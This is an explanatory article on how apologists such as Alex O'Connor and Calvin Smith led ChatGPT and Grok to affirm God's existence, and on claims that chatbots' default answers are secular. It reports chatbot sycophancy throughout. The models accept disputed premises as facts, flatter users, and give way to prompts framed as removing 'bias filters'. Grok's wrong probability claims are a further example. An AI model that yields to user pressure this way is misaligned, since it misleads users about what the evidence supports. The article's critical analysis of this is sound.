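# Christian apologists testing chatbots on God's existence and alleging bias

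## Who questions chatbots about God, and where the answers come from

Apologetics is the reasoned defence of Christian belief. Since 2023, apologists, along with pastors and commentators who share their aims, have asked chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude about God and published the conversations. Some report that the software "admitted" that God exists. Others complain that its ordinary answer leans towards unbelief or leaves religion out. A few hold both views, which are compatible. Someone who thinks the developers have biased the ordinary answer can treat an affirmative one, drawn out by patient questioning, as the answer that the bias was hiding.

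### The questioners

William Lane Craig, a philosopher and theologian with a podcast called Reasonable Faith, is one of the more academic apologists. Calvin Smith, who leads Answers in Genesis Canada, is a creationist who reads the opening chapters of Genesis as literal history. Advocates of intelligent design claim that a designing mind best explains certain features of life, which most scientists reject as science. Their best-known organisation, the Discovery Institute, publishes the AI site Mind Matters (2025), where one contributor wrote that AI "is now functioning as an apologist for God".

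Others have an online audience or a congregation. Townhall, in *AI Model 'Affirms' the Gospel and Doubles Down* (2026), described Ruslan KD as a "popular Christian entrepreneur and YouTuber", and Jonathan Pokluda is a pastor in Waco, Texas. Pat Gelsinger, who once ran the chipmaker Intel, has also complained of bias. In *The faith deficit in artificial intelligence should alarm every American* (2026), he wrote that people who ask a chatbot about forgiveness or anxiety get "at best, therapeutic generalities". He now works for Gloo, a company that sells technology to churches, so he has a commercial stake in the matter as well as a religious one.

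Alex O'Connor, the British YouTuber whose videos apologists cite most, is not a believer. Formerly known as CosmicSkeptic, he uploaded his first video at 17 to argue that praying is pointless. He now has a reputation for respectful interviews with religious guests, and New Humanist's *From atheist YouTuber to praying for divine revelation* profiles him. Robin Schumacher, an apologist who writes for The Christian Post, calls him an "agnostic atheist" in an article that BibliaTodo reposted, meaning someone who acknowledges no deity and thinks the existence of one is unknown or unknowable.

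O'Connor's unbelief makes him an attractive witness for apologists, since nobody can accuse him of wanting the answer he got. But his questions aren't neutral, because he knows the arguments for God very well and plays the theist in these videos.

One of his chats is also the source of several later accounts. Schumacher wrote an article about the video of it, and the columnist Jessica Johnson then wrote about that article in both *Revelations from ChatGPT* (2025) and Creators Syndicate's *God and ChatGPT*.

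### The four arguments

The argument from contingency begins with contingent things, which might not have existed, such as a microphone or a planet. According to the argument, such things need an explanation, and the explanation must end in something that exists necessarily, meaning that it could not have failed to exist. The argument depends on the principle of sufficient reason, the premise that every contingent thing or fact has an explanation. Critics usually dispute that premise, suggesting that the universe, or the most basic level of physics, may just exist. Someone who accepts the premise still has to show that what exists necessarily is the God of Christianity.

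The kalam cosmological argument, which Craig did more than anyone to revive, has two premises: whatever begins to exist has a cause, and the universe began to exist. The conclusion is that the universe has a cause. Most of the dispute concerns the second premise. Big Bang cosmology describes expansion from a hot, dense early state, and physicists have not settled whether that state was an absolute beginning. Some critics also doubt that the first premise, a rule learned from things inside the universe, applies to the universe as a whole.

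The modal ontological argument uses the logic of possibility and necessity, and its best-known version is by the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga. If a necessarily existing God is possible, then God exists in every possible world, including this one. With G for "God exists", ◇ for "possibly" and □ for "necessarily", ◇□G entails □G in the standard modal system S5, and □G entails G. The reasoning is valid within that system, so critics dispute the opening premise, that a necessarily existing God is possible. This premise is stronger than it looks, because anyone who starts instead from "possibly, no such being exists" can use the same rules to conclude that such a being is impossible.

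In design arguments, the order of nature is evidence of a designer. Intelligent design, the biological version, rests on the premise that undirected processes such as natural selection could not have produced certain features of living things. Biologists overwhelmingly think they could have. Another version is based on physical constants that seem finely tuned for life, but critics question whether anyone can say how probable other values were.

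### From sermons to "fake gods": 2023 to October 2026

O'Connor's success with the modal argument most likely dates from late 2023. The Humanist's *Using the Bible to Explore ChatGPT’s Conception of Humanist Ethics*, an undated article, places it "late last year", on GPT-4. That rules out late 2022, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The article also mentions as recent a Congressional forum on AI that first met in September 2023. O'Connor's contingency video is later, from the summer of 2025 or shortly before, since Johnson called it recent in August of that year.

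- February 2023: clergy were trying ChatGPT on sermons, three months after its release. Fortune (2023) quoted Russell Moore, the editor of Christianity Today, who allowed that a chatbot could research and write but insisted that it "can't preach".
- May 2023: for Christianity Today's *Christians Are Asking ChatGPT About God. Is This Different From Googling?* (2023), the magazine asked eight experts, and ChatGPT itself, how chatbots would change the reading of the Bible.
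- Late 2023 (probably): O'Connor obtained ChatGPT's agreement with the modal ontological argument, after an attempt with the kalam on an older model had failed.
- June 2025: a columnist in The Washington Times took a ChatGPT answer as confirmation that a Christian life is the best path to health.
- By August 2025: O'Connor published his contingency conversation. By September Craig had reviewed it on his podcast, as Mind Matters reported.
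- January 2026: Gelsinger alleged a "faith deficit" in AI.
- June 2026: Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) covered tests of 27 models by CEFE-AI, a group with researchers from Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities.
- 1 October 2026: a user of X asked Grok to remove the "fake gods" from a picture. Grok returned Jesus alone, then posted replies affirming Christian doctrine.
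- 3 October 2026: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he was "very uncomfortable" with people ascribing "religious force" to AI models. Relevant, in *Sam Altman Is ‘Very Uncomfortable’ With People Treating AI Like a Religion* (2026), noted that he named no one.
- 8 October 2026: OpenAI published an analysis of the religious questions that ChatGPT receives.
- 29 October 2026: OpenAI announced an updated Model Spec, its published document on how its models should behave.

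### How many people ask, and what about

ChatGPT receives more than 70 million religion-related requests a week, according to an OpenAI analysis covering September 2025 to September 2026. Relevant's *ChatGPT Gets More Than 70 Million Religion Questions a Week* (2026) reports that about 22 million of these concern the study of religious texts, 16 million concern practices and holidays, and another 16 million concern beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. About 45% of all the requests are about Islam and 34% are about Christianity. Hinduism, Judaism and Buddhism together make up 7%.

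Christianity accounts for about 24 million requests a week. Nearly half of those are about Bible passages, and 13% are about worship, sermons or church practices. Relevant remarked that the average request sounds more like a church small group than a debate about God's existence. The published categories don't show how many people ask whether God exists, though such questions presumably fall under beliefs and meaning. So the conversations that apologists publish are not typical of how believers use chatbots. OpenAI's researchers reject the role that some apologists give AI, writing that it "is not - and should not become - an arbiter of religious truth", as quoted in Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible*.

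All of this is based on OpenAI's own count. Later reports, such as Evangelicals Now's *70 million religious questions put to ChatGPT each week* (2026), from the end of November, repeat the same numbers without independently checking them. In *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, Tejeda y Moreno (2026) asked how OpenAI recognises requests about small faiths as religious.

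The question matters beyond Paganism because estimates of how much chatbot use is religious differ widely. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts the volume by mid-2025 at over 2.5 billion messages a day, of which 70 million a week is about 0.4%. The Economist's *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests*, reposted by the Bible teacher Douglas Jacoby, reports that CEFE-AI found religious queries to be roughly 5% of a public set of chatbot conversations. Differences in period, users and units (messages versus conversations) could explain some of the gap, and a looser definition of "religious" could explain much more.

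Survey evidence suggests that a minority of people in the United States use AI for religious purposes. Ipsos polled 1,011 American adults in August 2026 for NPR's *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (2026). Among those who had used AI, 15% had studied Scripture with it and 11% had sought spiritual guidance from it. Nearly seven in ten said they would never seek such guidance.

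### How a chatbot's answer arises

A chatbot's reply depends on the text the developer trained the model on, later tuning on human feedback, the system prompt, and the conversation so far.

During training, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until the model assigns a high probability to the word or word fragment that comes next. That text includes sermons, sceptical blogs, and the works of Aquinas and Hume. An Indian IT professional, speaking anonymously, told Christianity Today in 2023 that the internet supplies both pro-Christian and anti-Christian writing. A model with only this training can continue a text from either point of view.

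Tuning on human feedback narrows the range of answers a chatbot gives and produces its recognisable style. People rate or compare candidate answers, and the developer trains the model further towards the answers they prefer or those favoured by the developer's written rules. On religion, the result is usually a pluralist answer, which sets out what believers, atheists and agnostics hold without endorsing any of them. The Humanist's writers got such an answer when they asked ChatGPT whether the Bible is ethical. They observed that giving several judgements equal authority is itself a position, something like cultural relativism. Writers for The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, put "Does God exist?" to several chatbots and found that the answers were much alike and differed mostly in detail. Similar training text and similar tuning would both produce that likeness, and the test alone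 can't separate their effects. Developers can also choose differently. According to Movieguide's *Here’s What ChatGPT Has to Say About Christianity*, the Chinese model DeepSeek avoids "sensitive" topics, including religion.

The system prompt is a set of instructions, normally hidden from users, that the model receives from the developer or operator before the user's message. It might set a tone, forbid a subject, or tell a Bible-study app's chatbot to answer as an evangelical would. Two products built on the same model can therefore give different answers to the same question about God.

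Last comes the conversation. For each new word the program computes a probability that depends on everything in front of it:

p(next word | system prompt, conversation so far)

It then usually picks at random among the likelier candidates, so two people who type the same question can get different wording. The default answer is what a chatbot says to a plain question when the user has set no conditions. Set parameters, a phrase that follows Smith's usage, are conditions a user states before asking, such as what may count as evidence. These conditions and the chatbot's own earlier replies become part of the text on which every later word depends. If the chatbot has already written "yes, contingent things need an explanation", a consistent next step becomes more probable.

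A chatbot's weights stay the same while people chat. If O'Connor gets a chatbot to agree with him, that agreement is in the text of his conversation, and a stranger who opens a new chat starts without it. *Millions turn to AI chatbots for spiritual guidance and confession* describes each response as emerging fresh from the prompt, with no permanent thread from one chat to the next. Some products, however, store notes about a user and feed them into that person's later chats. Developers may also train future models on past conversations, though one exchange about God would be one among millions. But one user out-arguing a chatbot does not change its position for everyone. Anyone can check this by opening a new chat with the memory feature off and asking the plain question again.

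A chatbot's agreement may also reflect sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user or give way under pressure, whatever the merits. Feedback probably contributes to this, since people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. Ryan Beck, the technology chief of the prayer app Pray.com, said chatbots are mostly yes-men and saw little harm in it. Heidi Campbell, who studies religion and technology at Texas A&M University, objected that they tell people what they want to hear. Both remarks appear in PC Press' *Nova religija*, a Serbian article that draws on New York Times reporting.

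A chatbot that accepts a conclusion because it follows from premises already granted is reasoning properly, but one that accepts the premises because the user keeps pressing is being sycophantic. Writers for The Humanist demonstrated the second case from the unbelieving side, in tribute to O'Connor. They led ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, to conclude that "The Christian Bible is unethical" from the premises that any document advocating slavery is unethical and that the Bible advocates it. They admitted to cheating a little by switching from "allows" to "advocates", leaving "ethical" undefined, and going back over both premises when the chatbot first returned to its usual relativism. When they tried in a separate conversation to get the opposite verdict, that the Bible is ethical, they failed. One pair of chats is weak evidence, but it suggests that pressure works much better in some directions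 than in others.

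## How a conversation brings ChatGPT to say that God exists

O'Connor has twice led ChatGPT to agree that God exists. Both times, ChatGPT accepted an early premise that philosophers dispute, and much of the rest of the argument depended on it.

### The modal conversation

In the 2023 conversation O'Connor used Plantinga's modal ontological argument. The Humanist reported the outcome without the dialogue, but the argument is short enough to show what he needed from the model. The user supplies a definition, that God is a being who exists necessarily or not at all, and then asks whether such a being is possible. With G for "God exists", a yes is enough for this proof:

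1. ◇□G: possibly, God necessarily exists (the model's concession).
2. ◇□G → □G: a theorem of S5.
3. □G: God necessarily exists, from lines 1 and 2.
4. G: God exists, since whatever is necessarily true is true.

S5 is the system of modal logic in which every possible world is possible relative to every other. If God exists necessarily in even one world, God exists in every world that is possible relative to it, which in S5 means every possible world, including ours.

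The same logic also works against God:

1. ◇¬□G: possibly, God does not necessarily exist.
2. ◇¬□G → ¬□G: also a theorem of S5.
3. ¬□G: God does not necessarily exist, from lines 1 and 2.
4. ¬G: God does not exist, since by definition God exists necessarily or not at all.

Exactly one of the two opening premises is true. S5 doesn't settle which, so the possibility premise does all the work.

A chatbot tuned to be even-handed about religion will probably grant the premise that God's existence is possible, in the ordinary sense of something like "for all anyone knows". The proof needs a stronger sense, that God exists in at least one possible world. A mathematician can say that an unproved conjecture may be true or may be false, but if it is false, it is false in every possible world. Plantinga himself claimed only that it is rational to accept the premise, not that the argument proves God's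 existence. Craig also defends a version of the argument, and a critic in Philosophy Now's *Taking Issue with The God Issue* objects to a different step, the identification of a "maximally great being" with God.

O'Connor changed both the model and the argument after his attempt with the kalam argument failed, so that failure doesn't show that the modal argument is more persuasive.

### From a microphone to "it's a fact"

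The 2025 conversation has left a fuller record. Christianity Is Not Left Wing's *ChatGPT says it's a fact that God exists* (2025), a blog's repost of Schumacher's column, has the longest extract. Jesus.ch's *ChatGPT*, a German-language report, adds the opening question. Crisis Magazine's *ChatGPT and the Return of God* (2025), an essay by Scott Ventureyra, who has a doctorate in philosophical theology, adds part of the middle. Together they give this sequence:

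| Step | What O'Connor supplies | What ChatGPT grants |
|---|---|---|
| Ground rules | Asks whether it has beliefs, and wants facts only | It has no beliefs and relies on facts |
| Microphone | Asks why the microphone exists | It is contingent, and has a reason or cause |
| Regress | Presses on where the chain of causes leads | Without a necessary foundation, no cause in the chain would have causal power |
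| Beginning | Asks whether the universe is eternal | No, it began about 13.8 billion years ago |
| Necessary being | Asks whether a necessary being outside the universe is a fact | Yes, it follows logically |
| Will | Describes a being that acts "through its own will" | The being must have a will |
| Name | Asks what to call such a being | Most people would say "God" |
| Verdict | Asks whether God's existence is a fact | Yes, given the reasoning so far |

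The principle of sufficient reason enters the conversation when ChatGPT writes that the microphone's presence "means there's a reason or a cause for it being there". This is uncontroversial for a microphone, which somebody made and set up, but the argument requires the same principle to hold for every contingent thing and for the whole collection of them. In the published extracts, O'Connor never asks ChatGPT to agree to that separately.

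The order of O'Connor's questions may have mattered. He started from an object on his desk and did not bring up God until near the end. In Shmoozing's podcast episode *I got ChatGPT to believe in God*, God was already the subject, and ChatGPT had just described belief in a creator as a matter of faith, when a Rabbi Zeldman asked outright whether every finite thing has a cause. ChatGPT answered "Not necessarily". The two men may have used different versions of ChatGPT, so the comparison is only suggestive.

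After the microphone question, ChatGPT still allowed that the chain of explanations might either end in something necessary or continue endlessly through contingent events. At the regress step, it ruled out the endless chain on the grounds that a series of contingent causes with nothing necessary beneath it would have no causal power at all. It added that this "isn't just a popular philosophical view" but follows from the facts.

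This is the weakest moment in the conversation. Every member of an endless chain is caused by the one before it. Something is missing only if the chain as a whole also needs an explanation, or if each member can only get its causal power from elsewhere. Philosophers disagree about whether either is true. O'Connor had asked for facts only, which is a set parameter in Smith's sense, but ChatGPT treated a disputed philosophical thesis as a fact.

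Craig noticed the same premise and approved of it. According to Ventureyra, he remarked that the model presupposed the principle of sufficient reason and left no room for "unexplained brute facts". He and the critics agree about where the premise entered the conversation but not about whether it is true.

One well-known objection to the principle comes from Peter van Inwagen, whom Ventureyra lists among the Christian thinkers whose work has shaped these tools. Van Inwagen treats all the contingent facts together as one enormous fact and asks what explains it. If the explanation is a necessary fact, then whatever follows from it seems to be necessary too, and nothing was contingent after all. If the explanation is a contingent fact, it is already part of the enormous fact and would have to explain itself. So at least one contingent fact, the enormous one, appears to have no explanation. Some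 defenders of the principle reply that an explanation need not make what it explains inevitable. Others accept a weaker principle, arguing that it is never reasonable to treat a particular unexplained fact as having no explanation.

The step about the will depends on the universe having begun, so O'Connor borrowed part of the kalam argument here. Craig traces the reasoning to the medieval Muslim theologian al-Ghazali. It holds that a purely mechanical cause that had always been in place would have produced the universe from all eternity or never, so since the universe began, a free agent must have chosen to start it. Critics can answer that chance processes such as radioactive decay also produce effects without a fixed schedule. They can add that if time began with the universe, there was no earlier period in which a mechanical cause existed without producing the universe.

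ChatGPT's claim that the universe had "a specific starting point" also goes beyond what cosmologists have established. Schumacher thinks the claim is secure and cites the physicist Alexander Vilenkin, who said in 2012 that all the evidence favours a beginning. Schumacher admits that O'Connor could have raised the multiverse here but didn't.

The question about the name concerned English usage, and ChatGPT answered that "God" is the term people most often use. O'Connor's next question turned that label into a claim about existence. According to Schumacher's extract, ChatGPT answered that, on the premises they had discussed, the existence of "such a being referred to as God" was "factually supported". O'Connor then concluded that the discussion had led to God's existence "as a matter of fact", and ChatGPT replied "Yes". Ventureyra quotes a blunter sentence, in which ChatGPT itself calls God's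 existence a fact "based on the reasoning we followed". In both versions the answer depends on the earlier steps, but the headlines leave out that condition.

O'Connor also got ChatGPT to confirm that he had given it no prior prompting. This was true in that he hadn't announced his subject, but he had set the rule about facts, chosen the order of the questions and included the will in his description of the being before asking for its name.

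### What apologists took from it

Schumacher's headline was "ChatGPT says it's a fact that God exists". He argued that the model was reasoning from facts, not hallucinating. He conceded that it had not declared that the God of the Bible exists, but said his main point was that belief in a creator is not childish or unreasonable. The conversation is compatible with that modest conclusion, but philosophers had taken the argument seriously for centuries before ChatGPT repeated it. Schumacher returned to the stronger claim in his last line.

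Craig discussed the conversation in two Reasonable Faith podcast episodes, *AI and the Argument From Contingency Part One* and *AI and the Argument from Contingency Part Two*. The first episode's blurb accurately describes the method when it says that O'Connor "leads ChatGPT to a startling conclusion". Crisis Magazine reports that Craig was delighted. A student had told him that middle schoolers ask AI whether God exists and are told that belief is the most logical position. Craig said he had always wanted to influence culture but "never dreamed this might be accomplished through shaping AI". He also warned that AI aggregates rather than thinks.

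If ChatGPT aggregates what people have written, that includes a good deal of Craig's work, so its agreement with him is not independent support. It may be a fair sign of his influence. Ventureyra nearly says this when he writes that decades of work by Craig, Plantinga, Richard Swinburne and others found its way into the technology, yet he concludes that AI "now testifies to the rationality of faith". His other evidence is a summary of his own writings that a friend obtained from ChatGPT. The summary, which included a version for a four-year-old, explains his beliefs but doesn't endorse them.

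Captain Cassidy, an ex-Christian blogger, replied to Schumacher in Roll to Disbelieve (2025). She thinks O'Connor wanted to show that ChatGPT will produce falsehoods if a user sets the rules carefully enough. She also objects that the argument doesn't establish that there is exactly one necessary thing, or that this thing is supernatural, and that it gives no reason to reject an infinite regress except that apologists need to. But the claim about borrowed causal power is a reason, though a disputed one. She also calls the conclusion "objectively untrue", but the conversation doesn't show whether it is true or false.

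### One word, a hypothetical, and no data

Other apologists have got a favourable answer in one or two prompts. Pokluda asked ChatGPT to say in one word which of the world's religions is most likely to be true, and it answered "Christianity". The one-word limit left no room for the survey of views that ChatGPT usually gives. Pokluda was also asking it to compare religions rather than judge whether any of them is true, and a person who thinks every religion improbable can still say which is most likely.

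In a much stronger follow-up, ChatGPT wrote that the evidence "overwhelmingly supports" the resurrection, according to Movieguide. ChatGPT had already given its one-word verdict in the chat, so a defence of that verdict was the natural next thing to write. Many historians would reject the word "overwhelmingly". Movieguide doesn't say whether Pokluda used a new chat or one with earlier messages.

Ruslan's best-known clips depend on hypotheticals. GoTranscript's *Ruslan Discusses Faith and Skepticism with ChatGPT* transcribes a video in which he replays them. In one, ChatGPT says that if it were a human, it would believe that "this universe was created". In the other, it says that if it had to choose a religion, it would choose Christianity. By Ruslan's account, the question about religion began with "if God exists", so the answer took God's existence for granted. He doesn't replay the prompt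 for the other answer, so it is harder to assess. Most humans believe in a god of some kind, so a model imitating a typical person might give that answer.

The rest of that video shows how readily ChatGPT plays a role. Ruslan told it to question him as the world's smartest sceptical atheist and not to hold back. It raised the problem of evil, hell, and the billions of people who follow other religions. Then it restated his answers and praised them, calling one "a powerful way to reframe it". A determined sceptic would have pressed harder, and the compliments look like sycophancy.

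In 2026 a prompt circulated that told ChatGPT to ignore all worldly data and reason from pure logic. The newsletter Decisive Liberty reports that the model answered with four arguments and the conclusion that something greater exists. ChatGPT can't follow that instruction, because its weights are the product of such data and it has no separate faculty of logic. The prompt can change the style of the answer and probably steers it towards a priori arguments, which don't depend on observation but are also in the training text.

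### The same method, with the answer "No"

A short prompt can also lead ChatGPT to say that God does not exist. In *I Asked ChatGPT if God Exists. Its Answer?*, the atheist blogger Ryan Boissonneault (2026) describes logging out and opening a private browsing window so that no chat history could influence the reply. He then asked: "If forced to answer yes or no, does God exist?" ChatGPT answered "No", saying that there isn't enough publicly verifiable evidence.

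ChatGPT then heavily qualified its "no". It mentioned the origin of the universe, consciousness and objective morality as serious grounds on which some people infer God. It also described the "no" as the answer it would choose under Boissonneault's forced condition, not as a claim to have settled the question. When he asked whether Jesus existed as a historical figure, it said yes and cited the agreement of historians.

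Boissonneault was more careful than most of the apologists, since he published his exact prompt and controlled for chat history. He admitted that he partly wanted to taunt believers and that AI hasn't settled anything. But he made the apologists' mistake in the other direction when he concluded that AI, weighing "the sum total of human knowledge", finds no compelling reason to believe in God. ChatGPT told Pokluda that the evidence for the resurrection was overwhelming and told Boissonneault that the evidence for God was insufficient, and neither reply can count as the considered verdict of human knowledge if the other is ignored.

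### What researchers have measured

Research on sycophancy has moved from single replies towards longer conversations. *SPINE* (2026) reviews earlier tests, in which a user challenges an answer once or over about five turns, and reports that models shift towards beliefs that users express. Its own test runs for up to 25 turns, with each challenge written in response to the model's last reply. O'Connor also bases each question on the last answer, but he mostly collects small agreements, while *SPINE*'s challenges press the model to change an answer it has already given. A measure of sycophancy would detect only the agreements that the model gave without a reason.

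*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) offers a definition that fits his conversation better. Let x be a question, y the model's answer and c everything said beforehand. A shift in stated belief is then a change from

p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c)

where ∅ means that nothing came before. Applied to O'Connor, this would mean putting "Does God exist?" to many fresh chats, and then many times at the end of his conversation. The difference between the two sets of answers would be the effect of the conversation. His video supplies one answer from the end.

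*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) asked models a survey question about belief in God 100 times. The four possible answers combine whether the person believes in God with whether they have always held that view. None of them suits an agnostic, or a chatbot that would otherwise decline to take a side. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) uses the same question and converts the answers to scores of 0, 3.33, 6.67 and 10.

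The effect of forcing models to choose depends on how often they would decline if they could. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models about their preferences between values and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". They gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. A forced choice between two answers would have hidden these responses. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked a model how it valued lives in different countries. The scores were fairly even on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, but a ranking of countries appeared on a four-point scale without one.

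*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), however, found that adding "skip" or "prefer not to answer" to tests of social bias rarely moved the models' preferences by more than five percentage points. When a model did answer, it leaned much as it had under forced choice. *GYROval* (2026) reviews work on the question and reports that forced formats do change answers, but that researchers disagree about in which direction.

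So Boissonneault's "No" and Pokluda's "Christianity" may each reflect a real lean in the model. Forcing an answer hides how often the model would have declined to give one, but it doesn't necessarily create the lean. However, these studies concern values, lives and social groups, and models might behave differently when asked about God.

### Would ChatGPT agree to anything?

Defenders of these videos can reply that chatbots don't agree to just anything. O'Connor probably could not get ChatGPT to call a flat earth a fact by the same patient questioning. Other attempts give this reply some support. The kalam argument failed on the older model, Zeldman met resistance on his opening premise, and The Humanist's writers could not get a chatbot to call the Bible ethical. ChatGPT's agreement is therefore some evidence that the argument is coherent and that capable people have defended it in print.

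But a flat earth is too easy a comparison, because the evidence against it is overwhelming and nearly all the serious writing in a model's training text rejects it. On God's existence, the training text contains able arguments on both sides, so a model could reject a flat earth and still agree with either side about God. Cassidy concedes something similar in passing when she says she thinks O'Connor could have used the same trick to prove that ghosts exist, except that far less apologetics supports their existence.

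A fairer control would be a respectable argument for the opposite conclusion, presented with the same skill and under the same rule about facts. Van Inwagen's objection would work for the contingency conversation. For the modal conversation, the tester could use the reverse proof, whose opening premise differs from Plantinga's by a single "not", and ask ChatGPT to grant that premise first in half of the chats. If ChatGPT tended to grant whichever premise came first, its agreement would reflect the order of the questions and would not be evidence for either conclusion.

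## The charge that the default answer is secular

People who accuse chatbots of secular bias usually object to the default answer, but for different reasons. Some object when a chatbot defers to scientific consensus on questions such as where life came from. Some object to the pluralist answer, which treats God's existence as an open question. Others object when someone asks for help with grief or a failing marriage and the reply doesn't mention prayer or a pastor.

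Each complaint needs its own evidence. Reporting the consensus on evolution doesn't imply any view about God, since many Christians accept evolution. To prove bias there, a critic would have to show that the chatbot misreports the consensus or that the scientists are wrong. A pluralist answer would be biased if it argued one side less well than the other, or if the chatbot hedged about religion but spoke plainly about equally disputed subjects. Omission is harder to judge because whether it shows bias depends on what the user wanted, which is often unclear from the conversation.

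### Grok with parameters and without

Calvin Smith's complaint is about consensus. In July 2025 he posted the first in a series of videos in which he questions Grok 4, shown as an animated hologram. Christian Daily's *Apologist's Grok 4 AI 'origin of life' experiment highlights contrast* describes the conversation, which had two phases.

In the first phase Smith told Grok to use only "strict logic, mathematical probability, and observational science", and to ignore ideology, materialism and any scientific consensus that didn't meet those tests. He asked how likely it was that the simplest possible life form had assembled itself within the Earth's 4.5 billion years. Grok put the chance of a minimal genome of about 200 to 300 genes at less than one in 10^200. Smith then asked about a single new gene of about 1,000 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, arising through random mutation, and Grok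 put that at one in 10^600. When Smith concluded that evolution was "mathematically impossible in the real world", Grok replied "Yes".

Grok soon agreed that intelligent design was the best explanation of life, that a designer must have a mind, and that an all-knowing, all-powerful God fits the requirements. A much less powerful designer would also fit them, but Smith didn't ask about one. Grok also called denying the designer "foolish" and agreed that this matched Psalm 14, in which the fool says there is no God.

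In the second phase Smith asked Grok to answer as it would for a first-time user. It now said that most scientists favour abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter, followed by evolution through natural selection, and mentioned intelligent design as a minority view. When Smith asked about the difference, Grok said that his parameters had "forced a deeper analysis", while its default reflected widely accepted views.

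According to Christian Daily, Smith closed by saying that he was illustrating how programming and the framing of questions affect an AI's answers, not claiming definitive proof. The conversation illustrates this well, but he claimed more in the video's title, "I Convinced Grok God Is Real (Using Math, Science, and Logic)".

### What one in 10^600 measures

DNA has four letters, so the number of possible sequences 1,000 letters long is

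4^1000 = 10^(1000 × log₁₀ 4) ≈ 10^602

Grok's figure is therefore roughly the chance of hitting one exact sequence in one random draw. Grok probably calculated its other figure, one in 10^200, differently, because 200 genes of that length would give odds of about one in 10^120,400. Its comparisons are also wrong. It likened the genome to picking one atom out of the observable universe (about one in 10^80), and the gene, which its figures make far less likely, to picking one grain of sand from all the world's beaches, which is much more likely than picking the atom.

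A more serious problem is that genes don't have to arise in one draw, and more than one sequence usually works. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, and several triplets can stand for the same amino acid, the building block of proteins. A thousand letters encode about 333 amino acids, and there are 20^333, or about 10^433, proteins of that length. So redundancy in the code alone removes about 170 of the 602 powers of ten. Many different proteins can also do the same job. The chance of success in one draw is the fraction of all sequences that work, and nobody has a general value for that fraction. Estimates differ by dozens of powers of ten, depending on the protein and on what counts as working.

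Selection changes the calculation much more. If each correct letter were kept when it turned up, each position would take four tries on average, and the whole gene would take about 4,000 tries instead of 10^602. This example makes evolution look much easier than it is, because evolution has no target sequence and half a gene may be useless. But it shows that the result depends almost entirely on whether partial progress is kept, and Grok calculated its figure as if it never is. Smith had also asked about mutations in existing DNA. New genes often begin as accidental copies of working genes rather than as random strings, and the copy can change while the original keeps functioning.

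Creationists reply that the intermediate sequences would have no function. Grok made this argument too, saying that no known mechanism preserves non-functional sequences over many generations until they become useful. That is wrong as stated, because cells copy harmless, useless DNA along with everything else. A better version is that selection can't guide a sequence that does nothing, so chance alone would have to carry it to the next useful form. It is fair to ask how far chance can carry any particular gene, but the figure of one in 10^600 doesn't answer that question.

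Smith's argument about the origin of life is stronger. As he pointed out, natural selection can't operate until something can reproduce. But his calculation assumes that the first living thing needed hundreds of modern genes at once, whereas researchers look for much simpler molecules that could copy themselves, such as short strands of RNA. Nobody has demonstrated the whole route from chemistry to a cell. Grok's default answer would have been better if it had distinguished evolution, which is well established, from the origin of life, which is unsolved.

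Even if the tiny probability for one natural route is correct, it doesn't make design likely. Showing that design is likely would require comparing it with the other natural routes, and Grok never estimated how probable a designer was.

### Did the parameters remove a bias?

Coconote's *Geology Principles and Fossilization*, a machine transcript of another conversation in the series, records the parameters in Smith's own words. He asks for yes-or-no answers where possible, rules out both belief in God and materialism as starting points, and tells Grok to avoid consensus science because it "can sometimes get it wrong".

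Asking a chatbot to reason instead of reporting a majority view is reasonable. But the consensus on evolution or the age of rocks summarises a great deal of indirect evidence, and Smith's rules discouraged Grok from using that evidence as well. In the geology conversation, Grok concedes that nobody has watched rock form by slow deposition over millions of years, then concludes that slow-and-steady geology has "no validity". Smith doesn't ask whether anyone has watched a global flood lay down the world's rock layers, which nobody has. The conversation also moves from the claim that each fossil needs rapid burial to the claim that the layers as a whole formed rapidly, which doesn't follow, because long periods could separate one rapid burial from the next.

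The Natural Historian's *Calvin Smith's (AiG) New Series Has a Fatal Flaw*, by a Christian biologist, makes a similar objection to a 2026 article by Smith. It argues that if claims about the unobserved past aren't real science, then neither are creationist claims about Noah's flood and how animals spread after it. So the parameters replaced deference to authority with a standard of evidence that Smith applied to only one side. A fairer test would have allowed inference from indirect evidence and asked Grok for the best objection at every step.

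*Ya can't say that God does not have a sense of humor* (2025), a believer's blog post, reports that the same parameters and similar questions produced "basically the same answers". This makes a lucky or edited conversation less likely, but it doesn't make the answers true, and the post also mentions an AI program being "manipulated" by its user.

Other apologists describe prompts like Smith's as stripping away "bias filters". *The Great and Powerful "I Convinced" of Calvin Smith!*, another Christian's blog post, credits the idea to Richard of the YouTube channel Tripe and What Not and criticises Smith for not crediting him. The blogger says ChatGPT refused to analyse statistics drawn from the Bible but agreed that it would do the same for *Moby-Dick* or *War and Peace*. If accurate, this is a double standard and better evidence of bias than anything in Smith's video.

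With the "filters" gone, though, ChatGPT and Grok both "admitted" that the Bible contains divinely encoded messages. Critics of Bible codes have found equally striking codes in those same two novels. Telling a model that its usual answer is biased makes an unusual answer more likely, whether or not that answer is good.

Grok's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence for similar reasons. The two sets of answers show that different instructions produce different replies, and the explanation is another reply, written after a long conversation in which Smith had treated the parameters as the rigorous way to think. The geology transcript shows how easily Grok's self-descriptions follow the conversation. Soon after Smith mentions Elon Musk's claim that Grok matches PhDs in every field, Grok describes its knowledge as equivalent to advanced expertise "as per recent claims". It also agrees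 that if consensus science held that 2 + 2 = 5, it would probably tell a first-time user "5", though any system that learned from text in which everyone said 5 might do the same. Grok's description of itself can't settle whether scientists have made such a mistake about evolution, which depends on the evidence.

### How models describe intelligent design

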